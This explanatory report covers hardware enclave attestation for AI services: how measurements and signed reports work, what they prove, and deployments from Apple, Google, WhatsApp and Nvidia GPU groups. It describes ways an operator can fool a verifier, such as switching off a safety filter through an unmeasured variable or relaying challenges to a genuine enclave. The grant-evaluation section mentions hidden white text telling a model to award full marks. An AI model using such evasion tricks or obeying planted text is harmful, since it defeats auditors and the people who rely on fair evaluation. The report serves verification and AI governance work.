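# Enclave attestation for AI systems: what it can verify and why it does not yet reach every deployment

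## What an enclave is and what its attestation proves

An enclave is a hardware-protected area of a processor. The programs and data inside it should be out of reach of everyone else with access to the machine, including the company that owns and administers it. In remote attestation, an enclave sends a signed report of the software it loaded to someone who cannot inspect the machine. Cloud providers sell the two together as confidential computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Common Terminology for Confidential Computing* (2022) limits that term to computation inside an attested hardware environment that keeps data secret and protects data and code from alteration.

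Attestation is useful for AI services. When a user types a question into an app and a server returns an answer, the user cannot see whether the server runs the model and safety filters that the operator has announced. Neither can an auditor, or a state that has signed a treaty limiting which models the other side may run. Asking the server does not help, because the operator controls it and can program it to return any version number. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that enclaves are attractive because the information comes from the chip instead of from the chip's operator. Whoever checks that information is the *verifier*, whether that is a user's app, a customer, an auditor or a treaty inspector.

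"Enclave" and "attestation" both have other meanings. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that "enclave" can also mean a separate component with its own processor and memory. The enclaves discussed here share both with the rest of the machine. In RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, "attestation" covers assurances about a model's fairness or performance, which a hardware attestation does not contain.

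### Isolation and encryption

On an ordinary cloud server, a program called the hypervisor divides the hardware into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor manages the memory of all the virtual machines and can therefore read it. Enclaves prevent the hypervisor from reading their memory, and *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes how Intel's current server design does this. Data are unencrypted only inside the processor package. The processor encrypts data before sending them to main memory, using a key that it generated for this one enclave and that never leaves the hardware. A hypervisor that tries to read the enclave's memory gets zeros. It can still overwrite that memory, but the hardware marks the altered block, and the enclave halts when it next tries to read that block.

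The operator can still switch the enclave off, deny it processor time, and see which memory addresses it uses, though not what they contain. The starting code is not secret, as ANSSI notes, because the processor needs it unencrypted to begin. But an enclave can start with a small public program and fetch the confidential parts later from encrypted storage.

This protection depends on a set of components working correctly, which security engineers call the *trusted computing base*. In Intel's design it includes the processor, several software modules that Intel writes and signs, and everything the customer runs inside the enclave. The hypervisor and the cloud company's staff are outside it, and excluding them is the purpose of the design. Intel publishes the source code of its modules, but Cheng and colleagues point out that customers must still trust that the version Intel signed matches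 the published source.

### One program or a whole virtual machine

Intel's older design, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects a single application. Early SGX enclaves had little memory and needed purpose-built software, which made them a poor fit for large AI models. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, which AMD has offered in its server processors since 2021, protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. An operator can move existing software into such a *confidential virtual machine* with few or no changes. The drawback is a larger trusted computing base, which now includes the operating system inside the enclave, so a flaw there matters as much as a flaw in the application.

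The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) treats the move to a confidential virtual machine, which encrypts its memory, as an entry level that falls short of confidential computing until the customer adds remote attestation. Without an attestation report to check, a customer cannot tell a confidential virtual machine from an ordinary one with the same label.

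The GPUs and other accelerators that do most of an AI model's arithmetic have their own cores and memory, which the main processor's memory protection does not cover. These accelerators now support attestation too, and a confidential virtual machine can bundle an accelerator's attestation report with its own.

### One attestation, step by step

A company might run a language model on rented servers with TDX, and a verifier might want to know what those servers have loaded.

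The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip at the factory. This key and the logic around it form the *root of trust*, and trust in every later signature depends on it. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for remote attestation, uses the term for components about which the machine generates no evidence, so someone else, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for them. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) explains that AMD's chip derives its signing key from both the fused secret and the version numbers of its firmware, so a chip with outdated firmware cannot produce the signature of an updated one.

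A *measurement* is a cryptographic hash, a short string that the hardware computes from a piece of code or data. Any change to the input gives a different string, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second input with the same string. During start-up, each stage measures the next before handing over control. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, which measures the kernel, the core of the operating system.

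TDX keeps the results in five registers for each enclave. One holds the measurement of the virtual firmware, and it closes before the enclave starts. The other four begin at zero and are available for what loads afterwards, such as configuration data, the kernel with its boot parameters, and applications. No software can simply write a value into these four. It can only extend them, by this rule:

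new value = SHA384(old value ‖ measurement)

SHA384 is a hash function with a 48-byte output, and ‖ means concatenation. Because each new value is computed from the old one, the final value depends on every item and their order. A malicious program that starts late can add entries, but it cannot erase the entry that an earlier stage made when loading it. AMD's processors apply much the same rule to the enclave's initial memory, page by page, to produce a single launch digest.

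The verifier sends a *nonce*, a fresh random number, and the enclave places it in a 64-byte field of its report. This prevents replay, in which an operator saves a good report, replaces the software, and then presents the old report. The old report would contain the wrong number.

The processor combines the register values, its firmware versions and the 64-byte field into a report, and adds an authentication code made with a key that works only on that machine. The quoting enclave, a small SGX enclave supplied by Intel, checks this code and adds a signature that anyone can verify remotely.

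To trust the signature, the verifier must trace the signing key back to the chip's manufacturer through a chain of certificates. Intel certifies the server's key, that key certifies the quoting enclave's key, and the quoting enclave's key signed the report. AMD's chain is similar and ends in the individual chip's key. The verifier also checks that no key in the chain has been revoked and that the firmware versions include the current security fixes.

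The verifier then compares the measurements with *reference values*, the measurements that the approved software should produce. It needs these values in advance because nobody can recover a program from its hash. The software's publisher can supply them, or the verifier can compile the source code and compute them itself if the build always produces the same binary.

An attestation report informs the verifier but prevents nothing by itself. The model's owner can use it to control access to the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The owner stores the weights encrypted on the server's disk and keeps the decryption key elsewhere. The owner's key server sends the key into the enclave only if the report passes. Otherwise, the operator cannot decrypt the weights. Cheng and colleagues describe this arrangement for encrypted disks in general, and Birkholz and colleagues list protecting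 machine-learning models among the standard uses of attestation. An auditor who holds no such key can only withhold approval.

### A changed filter setting

Suppose the company's service scores every answer for danger from 0 to 1 and blocks those above 0.5. After complaints about blocked answers, the operator raises the threshold to 0.99. Almost every answer now gets through, even though the model, the filter program and the rest of the software are unchanged.

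Whether the verifier notices depends on where the filter gets the number. In the first case, the number is in a configuration file, which the start-up program hashes into a register before the filter runs. In the second, it is in an environment variable, a value that the operator passes to a program as it starts, and no stage measures it. Below, R is the register's value without the setting, and c and c′ are the hashes of the old and new versions of the configuration file.

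| | Setting in a measured file | Setting in an unmeasured variable |
|---|---|---|
| Register at threshold 0.5 (the reference value) | SHA384(R ‖ c) | R |
| Register at threshold 0.99 | SHA384(R ‖ c′) | R |
| Result of the comparison | no match | match |

If the operator makes the change in the measured file, the report changes and the verifier rejects it. But by changing the unmeasured variable, the operator can effectively turn off the filter without breaking any cryptography, and the verifier still receives the same measurements under a valid signature from a genuine chip. Gloria Z considers such gaps perhaps the most likely way for these systems to fail, and describes how Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, closes one of them by having the hardware measure a boot command line that commits to a configuration file.

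A hash mismatch alone does not show what kind of change occurred, since even a corrected typing error in the configuration file would cause one. Data left out of the measurement is also not necessarily a security gap. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, AMD's launch measurement omits the contents of a page that lists the processor's features, but the security processor checks that page against a policy.

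### The claim proved, and four further claims

A successful attestation proves that a genuine chip of a particular type loaded particular software. Chip makers describe it about as narrowly. Powell writes that AMD's attestation gives confidence in the configuration of the platform and in the configuration and launch of the virtual machine. The proof assumes that the trusted computing base has no exploitable flaw and that the manufacturer has kept its keys secure, since anyone who can certify a key can forge a report without owning the chip.

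People tend to read four more claims into the result, and the report alone supports none of them.

1. *The software behaves well.* A hash identifies a program and carries no judgement on it. The attested code may delete every conversation or keep them all, and the cryptography works equally well in both cases. Somebody has to read or test the software, and then connect what they examined to the measured binary.

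2. *The software is still unaltered.* The measurements date from the moment of loading. An attacker who takes over the kernel afterwards can replace programs or configuration files without touching the registers. The nonce gives less help here than one might expect: it shows that the chip signed the report recently, while the values in the report may go back to a start-up months earlier. Birkholz and colleagues add that a machine's state can change immediately after it has produced its evidence, so that a verifier can shorten the interval but never close it.

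3. *The user is connected to this enclave.* An operator can run a correctly configured enclave next to an unprotected server, forward the verifier's challenge to the enclave, pass back the authentic report, and then process the user's questions on the unprotected server. The defence is to have the enclave generate a key pair and put a hash of the public key into the 64-byte field, where the signature covers it. The user's app then accepts only a connection that uses this key. Intel's and AMD's designs both allow it, but the firmware does not interpret the field, so the protection exists only if the software in the enclave fills it in and the app checks it. (A single hash over the key and the nonce together fits the space.)

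4. *Nothing else is running.* A report covers one enclave. The hypervisor can start a second one on the same machine with a different model and no filters, and neither enclave has access to information about the other, as Gloria Z observes. For a user who cares only about a single conversation this may not matter. An inspector who has to establish that a data centre runs only permitted models needs an account of all its computation, and a stack of valid reports does not supply one.

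## Which AI systems are verified through enclaves today

A few AI services let a user's device check the server's attestation report before it sends any data. Gloria Z describes four such designs in production, from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil. All four companies use enclaves to keep users' data private, even from the company itself. As a by-product, the designs also prove which software is running, because a user cannot know that a server keeps data private without knowing what the server does with it.

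In these designs, the app on the user's phone or computer is the verifier. It connects to the service, checks the report, and then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. The user does not need to do anything or know what an enclave is.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone or Mac. A messaging service can use end-to-end encryption because its servers only pass messages on, but a language model has to read a request to answer it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* notes that when such data is handled in the usual way, outsiders cannot verify a provider's promise not to keep logs, and administrators who repair a failing service can generally access the data.

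On servers with Apple's own chips, Apple protects the whole machine instead of one virtual machine on it. The operating system is a reduced version of iOS and macOS with no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose logging. Apple signs a list of permitted programs for each server, and nobody can add to that list while the server is running. A request then goes through these steps:

1. The phone asks for available servers. A load balancer, the component that spreads work across servers, returns a few of them without learning who is asking.
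2. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares its measurements with a *transparency log*. This is a public record of software releases. Apple can add entries to it but cannot remove any without detection.
3. The phone encrypts the request for the servers that pass. Nothing else in the data centre has a key to decrypt it.
4. A relay that another company operates forwards the request and hides the phone's internet address.
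5. The server answers and deletes the request.

Hiding the user's identity protects against an attacker who has broken into one server and wants a particular person's data. The attacker cannot steer that person's requests to the compromised server, so they would have to break into much of the system, which Apple is more likely to notice.

Apple publishes in the log the measurements of all the code. It promises to release each software image within 90 days of its log entry, or when the relevant software updates become available, if that is sooner. With the tools in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can download a release, start it in a virtual machine on a Mac, run demonstration models on it and modify it to look for weaknesses. A phone may trust a release for up to three months before outsiders can inspect it, but because the release is logged, Apple cannot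 quietly withdraw a bad one before researchers get to it. Researchers also work mostly from compiled programs, which are harder to review than source code. Apple has promised to release only part of the source code that matters for security.

In *PCC* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits raises the more basic objection that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple also designs the chips, writes the software and runs the data centres. Attestation is therefore useful against a rogue administrator or an outside hacker, but a user who distrusts Apple itself still has to trust it to certify keys honestly.

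### Apple's servers in Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with TDX-capable Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the software attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so stealing one vendor's key should not be enough to forge an acceptable report. Apple also keeps an append-only record of all Google hardware in the fleet, which makes it harder to add a tampered server undetected. These measures partly answer Trail of Bits' objection, but Apple alone still decides which software its devices accept.

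Unlike most users of confidential virtual machines, Apple counts the hypervisor and the rest of the host's software as part of the trusted computing base. It does not want to depend on the processor's isolation alone, because side-channel attacks can recover secrets from indirect traces such as timing. Its rules on publication and administrator access therefore cover the host's software as well as the software inside the enclave.

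Apple's most capable server model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on these machines. Apple says it handles complex reasoning and tasks that involve using other software, while a faster general model and an image model run on Apple's own chips. Attested services are no longer confined to small models or to one company's hardware. However, Apple announced the system before all its protections were in place. It planned to phase them in over the summer and publish a fuller technical guide later in the year.

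Christoffel (2026) reported in July, in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*, that Apple had also added a pop-up for features that send data to Google Cloud. Such a notice shows users where their data go but gives them no evidence about the software there.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched its own service in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes it as a way to use the company's most capable Gemini models with strong privacy. The first uses were modest, such as Magic Cue, which makes suggestions on the Pixel 10 phone, and summaries in the Recorder app (TechInformed, *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device level privacy*).

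Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the system's design. Ordinary processing runs in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. The models run on Google's own accelerators, called TPUs, on a hardened platform where administrators cannot open a command line. The phone checks the attestation of a front-end server, which then connects to the other servers, and these check one another's attestations. Google compares each server's measurements with internal reference values and gives the server a secret key if they match. A phone connects only to a server that can prove it has such a key.

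A phone using Google's system relies on Google for much of the checking. An iPhone compares measurements with a public log, and any researcher can eventually download the software behind an entry. Google publishes a hash of each application program before the program handles any traffic. Outsiders can see from these hashes that Google has released a new version, but not what it contains.

Google gave an outside auditor access to the programs and their source code, and it published a summary of the findings. In the initial release, outsiders had a list of hashes and the auditor's opinion of the design, but they could not yet examine the attestation evidence that connects these to the running servers. Google said future releases would let experts inspect the attestation evidence from phones and servers.

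### WhatsApp, Tinfoil and services for businesses

Meta's WhatsApp uses confidential virtual machines for a service called Private Processing. Privacy is an especially clear need here because WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, and an ordinary AI server would have to read them. Meta has published the design, and Trail of Bits has reviewed it. Much of the review's criticism concerned settings that the attestation measurement left out.

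Tinfoil sells private AI as its main product. According to Gloria Z, the first program to start inside its enclave collects attestation reports from the attached GPUs and adds the results to the report that the processor signs. The security blog Unmitigated Risk mentions another small provider, Confer, which processes users' AI conversations entirely inside an enclave.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, cites a Microsoft Azure service for businesses that runs a language model inside a confidential virtual machine. The service comes with a publicly verifiable policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's question). This is closer to what an auditor needs than a promise of privacy, because it specifies the model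 and its instructions.

### Why attestation started with these services

Attestation is expensive to design and maintain, and customer demand for privacy funds it. Gloria Z thinks governments could not realistically force AI companies to build attestation systems on a short timescale, and she places more hope in commercial demand. Once a company has built attestation for its customers, an auditor could request the same reports that a customer's app requests, which would save a regulator or treaty body a great deal of work. But the company would have to give the auditor access to every deployment, and selling a privacy product does not oblige it to do so.

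The companies also run these services under conditions that suit attestation. Apple and Google tightly control the buildings and machines. Apple, for example, takes high-resolution images of a server's components before sealing it and arming a tamper switch. The software changes in distinct releases, because an Apple server cannot load new programs while it is running. If engineers adjusted a service's programs and settings many times a day, each change would need a new reference value and somebody to assess it.

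Apple, Google and WhatsApp also supply the software on the user's device, so they can build the check into it. This is much harder for a service that people use through a web browser, because the code that performs the check normally comes from the company the user wants to check. Apple wrote in 2024 that neither phones nor browsers had a widely deployed way to confirm that a cloud AI service was running the software it claimed.

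### The main chatbots

Gloria Z's four examples do not include ChatGPT, Claude, the Gemini app, Meta AI or Grok. This is weak evidence about whether outsiders can attest the models behind them, because she chose examples that share a design and writes that many other AI companies use enclaves too. However, Google's documents limit its guarantees to features that run on Private AI Compute, and attesting one feature does not attest a company's other products. Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference, which Bicakci cites, but this does not give Claude's users a report to check.

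An enclave around an app does not cover a model that runs elsewhere. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs OpenClaw, an AI agent program, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The user can verify that the enclave loaded the right version of the agent. But the agent sends its prompts over the internet to Claude, which runs outside the enclave, so Anthropic can read them and the attestation report contains nothing about the model. A company could truthfully advertise such a product as running in an attested enclave, so a verifier has to check whether the enclave contains the model or only the software that calls it.

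### Model evaluations and public decisions

Enclaves can also help two organisations that do not want to show each other their data. A government evaluator may want to keep its test questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. The developer wants to keep the model's weights secret. If both load their material into an enclave whose software they have approved, the evaluator can receive the results without seeing the weights, and the developer does not see the questions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has piloted confidential evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Such a pilot does not change the public service, so somebody still has to compare the tested model's measurement with a report from the public service to confirm that customers use the same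 model.

Bicakci proposes enclaves for public funding agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. Such an agency wants to keep the model and the detailed scoring rules secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to them. A rejected applicant may want proof that the agency applied the announced model and rules to the document they submitted. The proposal builds on Attestable Audits, a design for running safety tests inside an enclave, and adapts it to documents from people with an interest in the result.

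The agency first signs a manifest with the hashes of the approved model, scoring rules, prompt template and software, and puts it in a transparency log. The public can then tell whether the rules have changed without being able to read them. When a proposal arrives, the agency's system hashes the original file. It removes hidden content, such as white text on a white background that instructs the model to award full marks, and hashes the cleaned version. The enclave checks the second hash, runs the model, and signs a record with these contents:

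- the hashes of the original file, the cleaned file, the complete input to the model and the model's output
- the measurement of the software, model and scoring rules, with the attestation report
- a timestamp from an independent service
- the output itself

An auditor with this record and the original file can check that the file is the one the applicant submitted, that the approved model and rules processed it, and that nobody changed the scores afterwards. A human panel still makes the funding decision.

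The cleaning takes place outside the enclave, so the attestation report does not cover it. The auditor would have to repeat the cleaning and compare the hashes to be sure that the agency did not remove a paragraph of the proposal along with the hidden text. Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so an agency could run a proposal several times and keep the signed record with the score it prefers. Every such record would be genuine, so the auditor would also need a reliable count of the runs. An inspector in a data centre faces the same completeness problem on a larger scale.

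Bicakci acknowledges that the record does not prove the scoring was fair. He would prefer an independent body to hold the manifest, because an agency that maintains its own has a conflict of interest. He argues in detail that attestation could serve people affected by a public decision, but he reports no prototype and no measurements of speed or cost, so his proposal should not count as a system in use.

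### Coverage as a product of four shares

*Coverage* here means the share of deployed AI computation whose identity an outside party can check by attestation. For a computation to count, it has to run on hardware that supports enclaves, the operator has to switch the protection on, outsiders have to be able to assess the software, and somebody has to check the reports. Each condition applies only to the computation that met the previous ones, so the shares multiply:

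coverage = capable hardware × protection switched on × assessable software × reports checked

Nobody has published reliable values for these shares, so the table uses invented figures to show how the formula behaves. The first row assumes that half of all computation runs on capable hardware, a fifth of that has protection turned on, 30% of that protected computation uses software that can be assessed, and half of that produces reports that someone checks. Each later row raises one share to 100%.

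| Invented case | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 1.5% |
| All hardware supports enclaves | 1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 3% |
| All capable hardware has protection on | 0.5 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 7.5% |
| Outsiders can assess all protected software | 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 | 5% |
| Someone checks every report | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 1 | 3% |

Even the largest of these improvements leaves more than 90% of computation uncovered. The table also overstates the gains, because it holds the other shares constant. Suppose every operator with capable hardware switched protection on, but the newly protected services kept their software secret. Protected computation would rise from 10% to 50% of the total, while the part with assessable software would stay at 3%. The assessable share of protected computation would therefore fall from 30% to 6%. Sales of confidential computing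 could grow fivefold in this way, but coverage would still be 0.5 × 1 × 0.06 × 0.5 = 1.5%, so outsiders could verify no more than before.

A similar problem arose with the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip standardised in 2003 that records what a computer loads when it starts. Unmitigated Risk recounts that manufacturers shipped the chip in millions of business laptops and servers, and that it could sign reports for a remote verifier. But nobody built a large-scale system for distributing and maintaining the reference values needed to check those reports, so most owners could not tell whether a report was good.

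A lack of capable hardware is probably not the main limit now either. According to the same blog, every major hardware vendor and cloud provider offered some form of confidential computing by 2025. In early 2026, most teams still lacked the expertise to use it.

The available adoption figures are much higher than 1.5%, but they measure different things. Unmitigated Risk's timeline cites a December 2025 survey by the market-research firm IDC, in which 75% of organisations were adopting confidential computing. The timeline doesn't say who sponsored the survey, which matters because chip makers and cloud companies benefit from an impression of wide adoption. It also doesn't define "adopting", so a company with one small trial might count the same as one that protects everything. The survey counted organisations, whereas coverage counts computation, and a handful of AI companies can account for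 a great deal of computation. The timeline also cites a forecast by Gartner, another research firm, that 75% of processing on untrusted infrastructure will use confidential computing by 2029. The forecast covers protected processing in general and doesn't estimate how much of it outsiders will be able to assess.

In the same IDC survey, 84% of respondents named validating attestation as their top challenge, which suggests that many organisations that buy the protection have trouble verifying it.

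## Extending protection from one processor to many accelerators

An ordinary program runs on capable hardware if one processor supports enclaves, but a large AI model needs that support in every chip that holds part of it and in the connections between the chips. This makes the first share in the coverage formula harder to raise for AI than for other software.

A processor's enclave can be big enough for a large model, but accelerators can't read the weights from it fast enough. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested a server with about 3 TB of main memory, and the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 1 to 2 TB. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and a model that uses all its weights has to read all of them for every token. In Yin and Wang's tests, a GPU read its own memory at about 3,000 GB per second, while the link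 from the main processor carried about 55 GB per second even with protection off. Moving 1 TB over eight such links at once would take more than two seconds per token. The weights therefore have to stay in the accelerators' own memory, outside the area the processor protects.

### What the accelerators and links need

Nvidia offers protection on two generations of GPU now in service, Hopper (such as the H100) and its successor Blackwell (such as the B200 and B300). Each GPU has its own root of trust. Nvidia fuses a private signing key into the chip during manufacture, and no software on the machine can read the key. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings, and a verifier traces the signature back to Nvidia, much as it traces a processor's signature to Intel or AMD.

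The link between processor and GPU needs encryption because an operator could attach a recording device to it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how this works. The confidential virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it in a *bounce buffer*, a region of unprotected memory that others on the server can read. The GPU copies the encrypted data into its protected memory and decrypts it there. Each message carries an authentication tag, so the GPU rejects altered data. Both ends also count messages and use the count in the encryption, so a recorded message fails to decrypt if an attacker resends it. The newer TDISP and IDE standards remove the need for the buffer, but the processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support these standards.

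Inside the GPU, a firewall, rather than encryption, protects the data. It blocks outside access to the protected part of the memory, as Yin and Wang explain, and lets the GPU compute at almost full speed.

When a model is split across several GPUs, the GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results over fast links that Nvidia calls NVLink. Anyone who tapped an unencrypted link could read those results. When the links are encrypted, the weights, prompts and generated text stay protected on the processor, on the links and in GPU memory, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes.

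The verifier also needs to know that the devices it checks are connected to one another. Otherwise an operator could attach a modified GPU to the enclave and forward the verifier's challenge to a genuine GPU in another machine. *Composite attestation* combines the reports of all the devices into one result. In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for this result on behalf of Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia. It has separate entries for the processor, the virtual machine and the GPUs, and an optional field for whether all of them are provably bound to one another ("true", "false" or "unknown").

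The May 2026 version of this draft assumes that GPUs share no confidential data over NVLink. It therefore suits servers that run a separate model on each GPU better than servers that split one large model across several. Some verification services already handle larger groups of GPUs. Intel's service accepts batches of GPU reports, and Google Cloud has a format for eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches that connect them.

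### Starting a protected group

Suppose a company wants to load an encrypted model onto a server with eight GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the hardware's part in the start-up, and Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the exchange with the key server. Together they give this order:

1. The operator switches the GPUs to protected mode and restarts them.
2. Each GPU checks that Nvidia signed its firmware, and refuses to run firmware that fails the check.
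3. The processor starts the confidential virtual machine and measures its software.
4. The driver, the program in the virtual machine that controls the GPUs, agrees on a secret session key with each of them. They can now exchange encrypted messages.
5. The virtual machine asks the key server for the model's decryption key. It receives a nonce and collects fresh reports from the processor and the GPUs.
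6. The verifier checks the reports against the reference values. It rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features, revoked certificates and any GPU state that nobody has approved.
7. If everything passes, the key server sends the decryption key to the virtual machine over an encrypted channel.
8. The software decrypts the weights, loads them onto the GPUs and begins to accept requests.

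When the virtual machine shuts down, the system clears the GPUs' state and destroys the session keys.

If seven GPUs pass and the eighth has outdated firmware, the key server should release no keys. Kostal and colleagues call this rule "all-or-nothing". The weights stay encrypted and the service does not start, even on the seven GPUs that passed. The rule makes sense because the eighth GPU would handle part of the model's calculations and could leak or alter them. For eight-GPU Hopper groups, Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* also requires every switch to be properly configured and the connections to match the expected layout.

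If a GPU fails, the operator can replace it or start a smaller group. Yin and Wang's B300 server supports groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs, so a single failure can cut the largest available group from eight to four. The draft format does not allow adding a GPU to a running group, because the report describes only the devices present when the evidence was collected. An operator with its own copy of the decryption key can still run the model without protection, but it would have no valid report to show.

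### Support by maker and generation

Nvidia's original design gave each confidential virtual machine a single GPU. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur documented eight-GPU groups for both Hopper and Blackwell, and in July 2026 Nvidia reported that its HGX B200 and HGX B300 systems protect up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink. In April 2026, Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that GPU protection did not yet support several GPUs working together. That claim, which comes from an older paper by Petrie and colleagues, fits the original design but was already out of date when Ansari repeated it.

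Tests partly confirm Nvidia's account. Yin and Wang, who work for the confidential-computing company Phala, ran two protected B300 GPUs that exchanged data at 510 GB per second. They also started four GPUs with healthy links but ran no computation on them, and a software bug prevented them from testing computation on eight. Nvidia's July benchmark used a model with 397 billion parameters at 8 bits each, or about 397 GB of weights. A B300 has 288 GB of memory, so the model almost certainly ran on at least two GPUs.

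Ansari is still right on the wider point that the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of accelerators, far more than any of these groups contains. The table shows the progress of Nvidia's support so far.

| Nvidia hardware | Date of support | Largest protected group | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generations before Hopper | no comparable protection | none | not applicable |
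| Hopper: H100, H200 | 2023 for one GPU; eight by August 2025 | 8 | unencrypted |
| Blackwell: RTX Pro 6000 | listed in May 2026 | 1 | no NVLink |
| Blackwell: HGX B200, HGX B300 | August 2025 for Blackwell in general | 8 | encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | announced in January 2026 | 72, according to Nvidia | encrypted |

On Hopper, Nvidia originally treated NVLink as untrusted, so GPUs had to encrypt everything they sent over it. The eight-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, avoids the resulting slowdown by sending this traffic unencrypted. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose the traffic. To compensate, the mode gives one customer all eight GPUs and all four switches, and Nvidia includes both the GPUs and the switches in the attestation.

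Blackwell encrypts the links, but customers can share the switches. Yin and Wang point out that the attestation evidence omits the operator's program for configuring those switches and the routing tables it writes. Encryption should keep misdirected data unreadable, but customers still cannot verify where the switches can send their data.

Software support can also lag behind the chips. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations*, which describes a standard software stack released in May 2026, lists multi-GPU protection for the B200 but not the B300. The stack also requires every GPU in a server to be in protected mode, so an operator cannot protect some and use the rest normally.

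The Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors that work as one machine. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts the links across the whole rack. In May, Red Hat (2026) still described the platform's protection as a future feature. In June, Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reported that the platform had entered production. At a conference that month, Nertney and Gilson (2026) of Nvidia described the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system, and listed difficulties with binding separate components together to prevent relay attacks. The figure of 72 comes from Nvidia's description of its product, and no independent test comparable to Yin and Wang's supports it.

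Attested services can also run without Nvidia hardware, as Apple's own-chip servers and Google's TPU platform show. But protection for a maker's processors does not automatically extend to its accelerators. AMD's SEV-SNP protects the main processor and can serve as the processor half of a protected group with Nvidia's GPUs, but it produces no report from an AMD accelerator. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves likewise isolate a processor and its memory. Ansari's comparison of enclave designs covers Intel, AMD's processors, Arm and Nvidia. It includes no accelerator from AMD, Amazon or Huawei, though this doesn't show that these chips lack protection. To count them towards coverage, a verifier would need the same kind of evidence that Nvidia's GPUs provide. Under a treaty, American inspectors would also have to trust Huawei to certify its keys honestly, just as Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia.

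### Fitting a trillion-parameter model

The memory needed for a model's weights follows from a simple formula:

bytes for weights = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with one trillion parameters needs 1 TB of memory at 8 bits per parameter and 2 TB at 16 bits. An eight-GPU B300 group has 8 × 288 GB, or about 2.3 TB. The online reference site AgentWiki lists 20.7 TB for the Vera Rubin rack. AgentWiki is a weak source, but the figure matches 72 GPUs with 288 GB each.

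| Protected group | Total memory | Left over at 8 bits | Left over at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100 GPUs with 80 GB each | 0.64 TB | does not fit | does not fit |
| 4 B300 GPUs | 1.15 TB | 0.15 TB | does not fit |
| 8 B300 GPUs | 2.3 TB | 1.3 TB | 0.3 TB |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 20.7 TB | 19.7 TB | 18.7 TB |

The leftover memory must hold, among other things, the intermediate results that the model keeps for each conversation to avoid processing earlier text again. If each conversation needed 2 GB, an illustrative figure, eight B300 GPUs could serve about 650 conversations at once with 8-bit weights, but only about 150 with 16-bit weights. So one protected server can hold a trillion-parameter model and serve users with it. If a GPU fails and the group shrinks to four, the 8-bit version still fits, but has room for only about 75 conversations.

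Training the same model involves far more hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months. A run on 8,000 GPUs would fill 1,000 groups of eight, or 112 Vera Rubin racks. Each group could report what it had loaded, but the groups would also have to exchange training updates over the data centre's network, because the protected NVLink connections do not extend between groups. Yin and Wang leave links between servers to future work, and Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* makes applications responsible for encrypting their own network traffic.

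A verifier of such a training run would have to check 1,000 combined reports and establish that the training software encrypts its traffic and exchanges data only with other attested groups. The software's measurement can help establish this if somebody has examined the code. But no ready-made report covers the whole run, so verifying a model's training is much harder than verifying the server that later answers users.

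### Accelerators with and without built-in protection

Many accelerators in use cannot attest themselves. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, sets out designs for accelerators that can and those that cannot.

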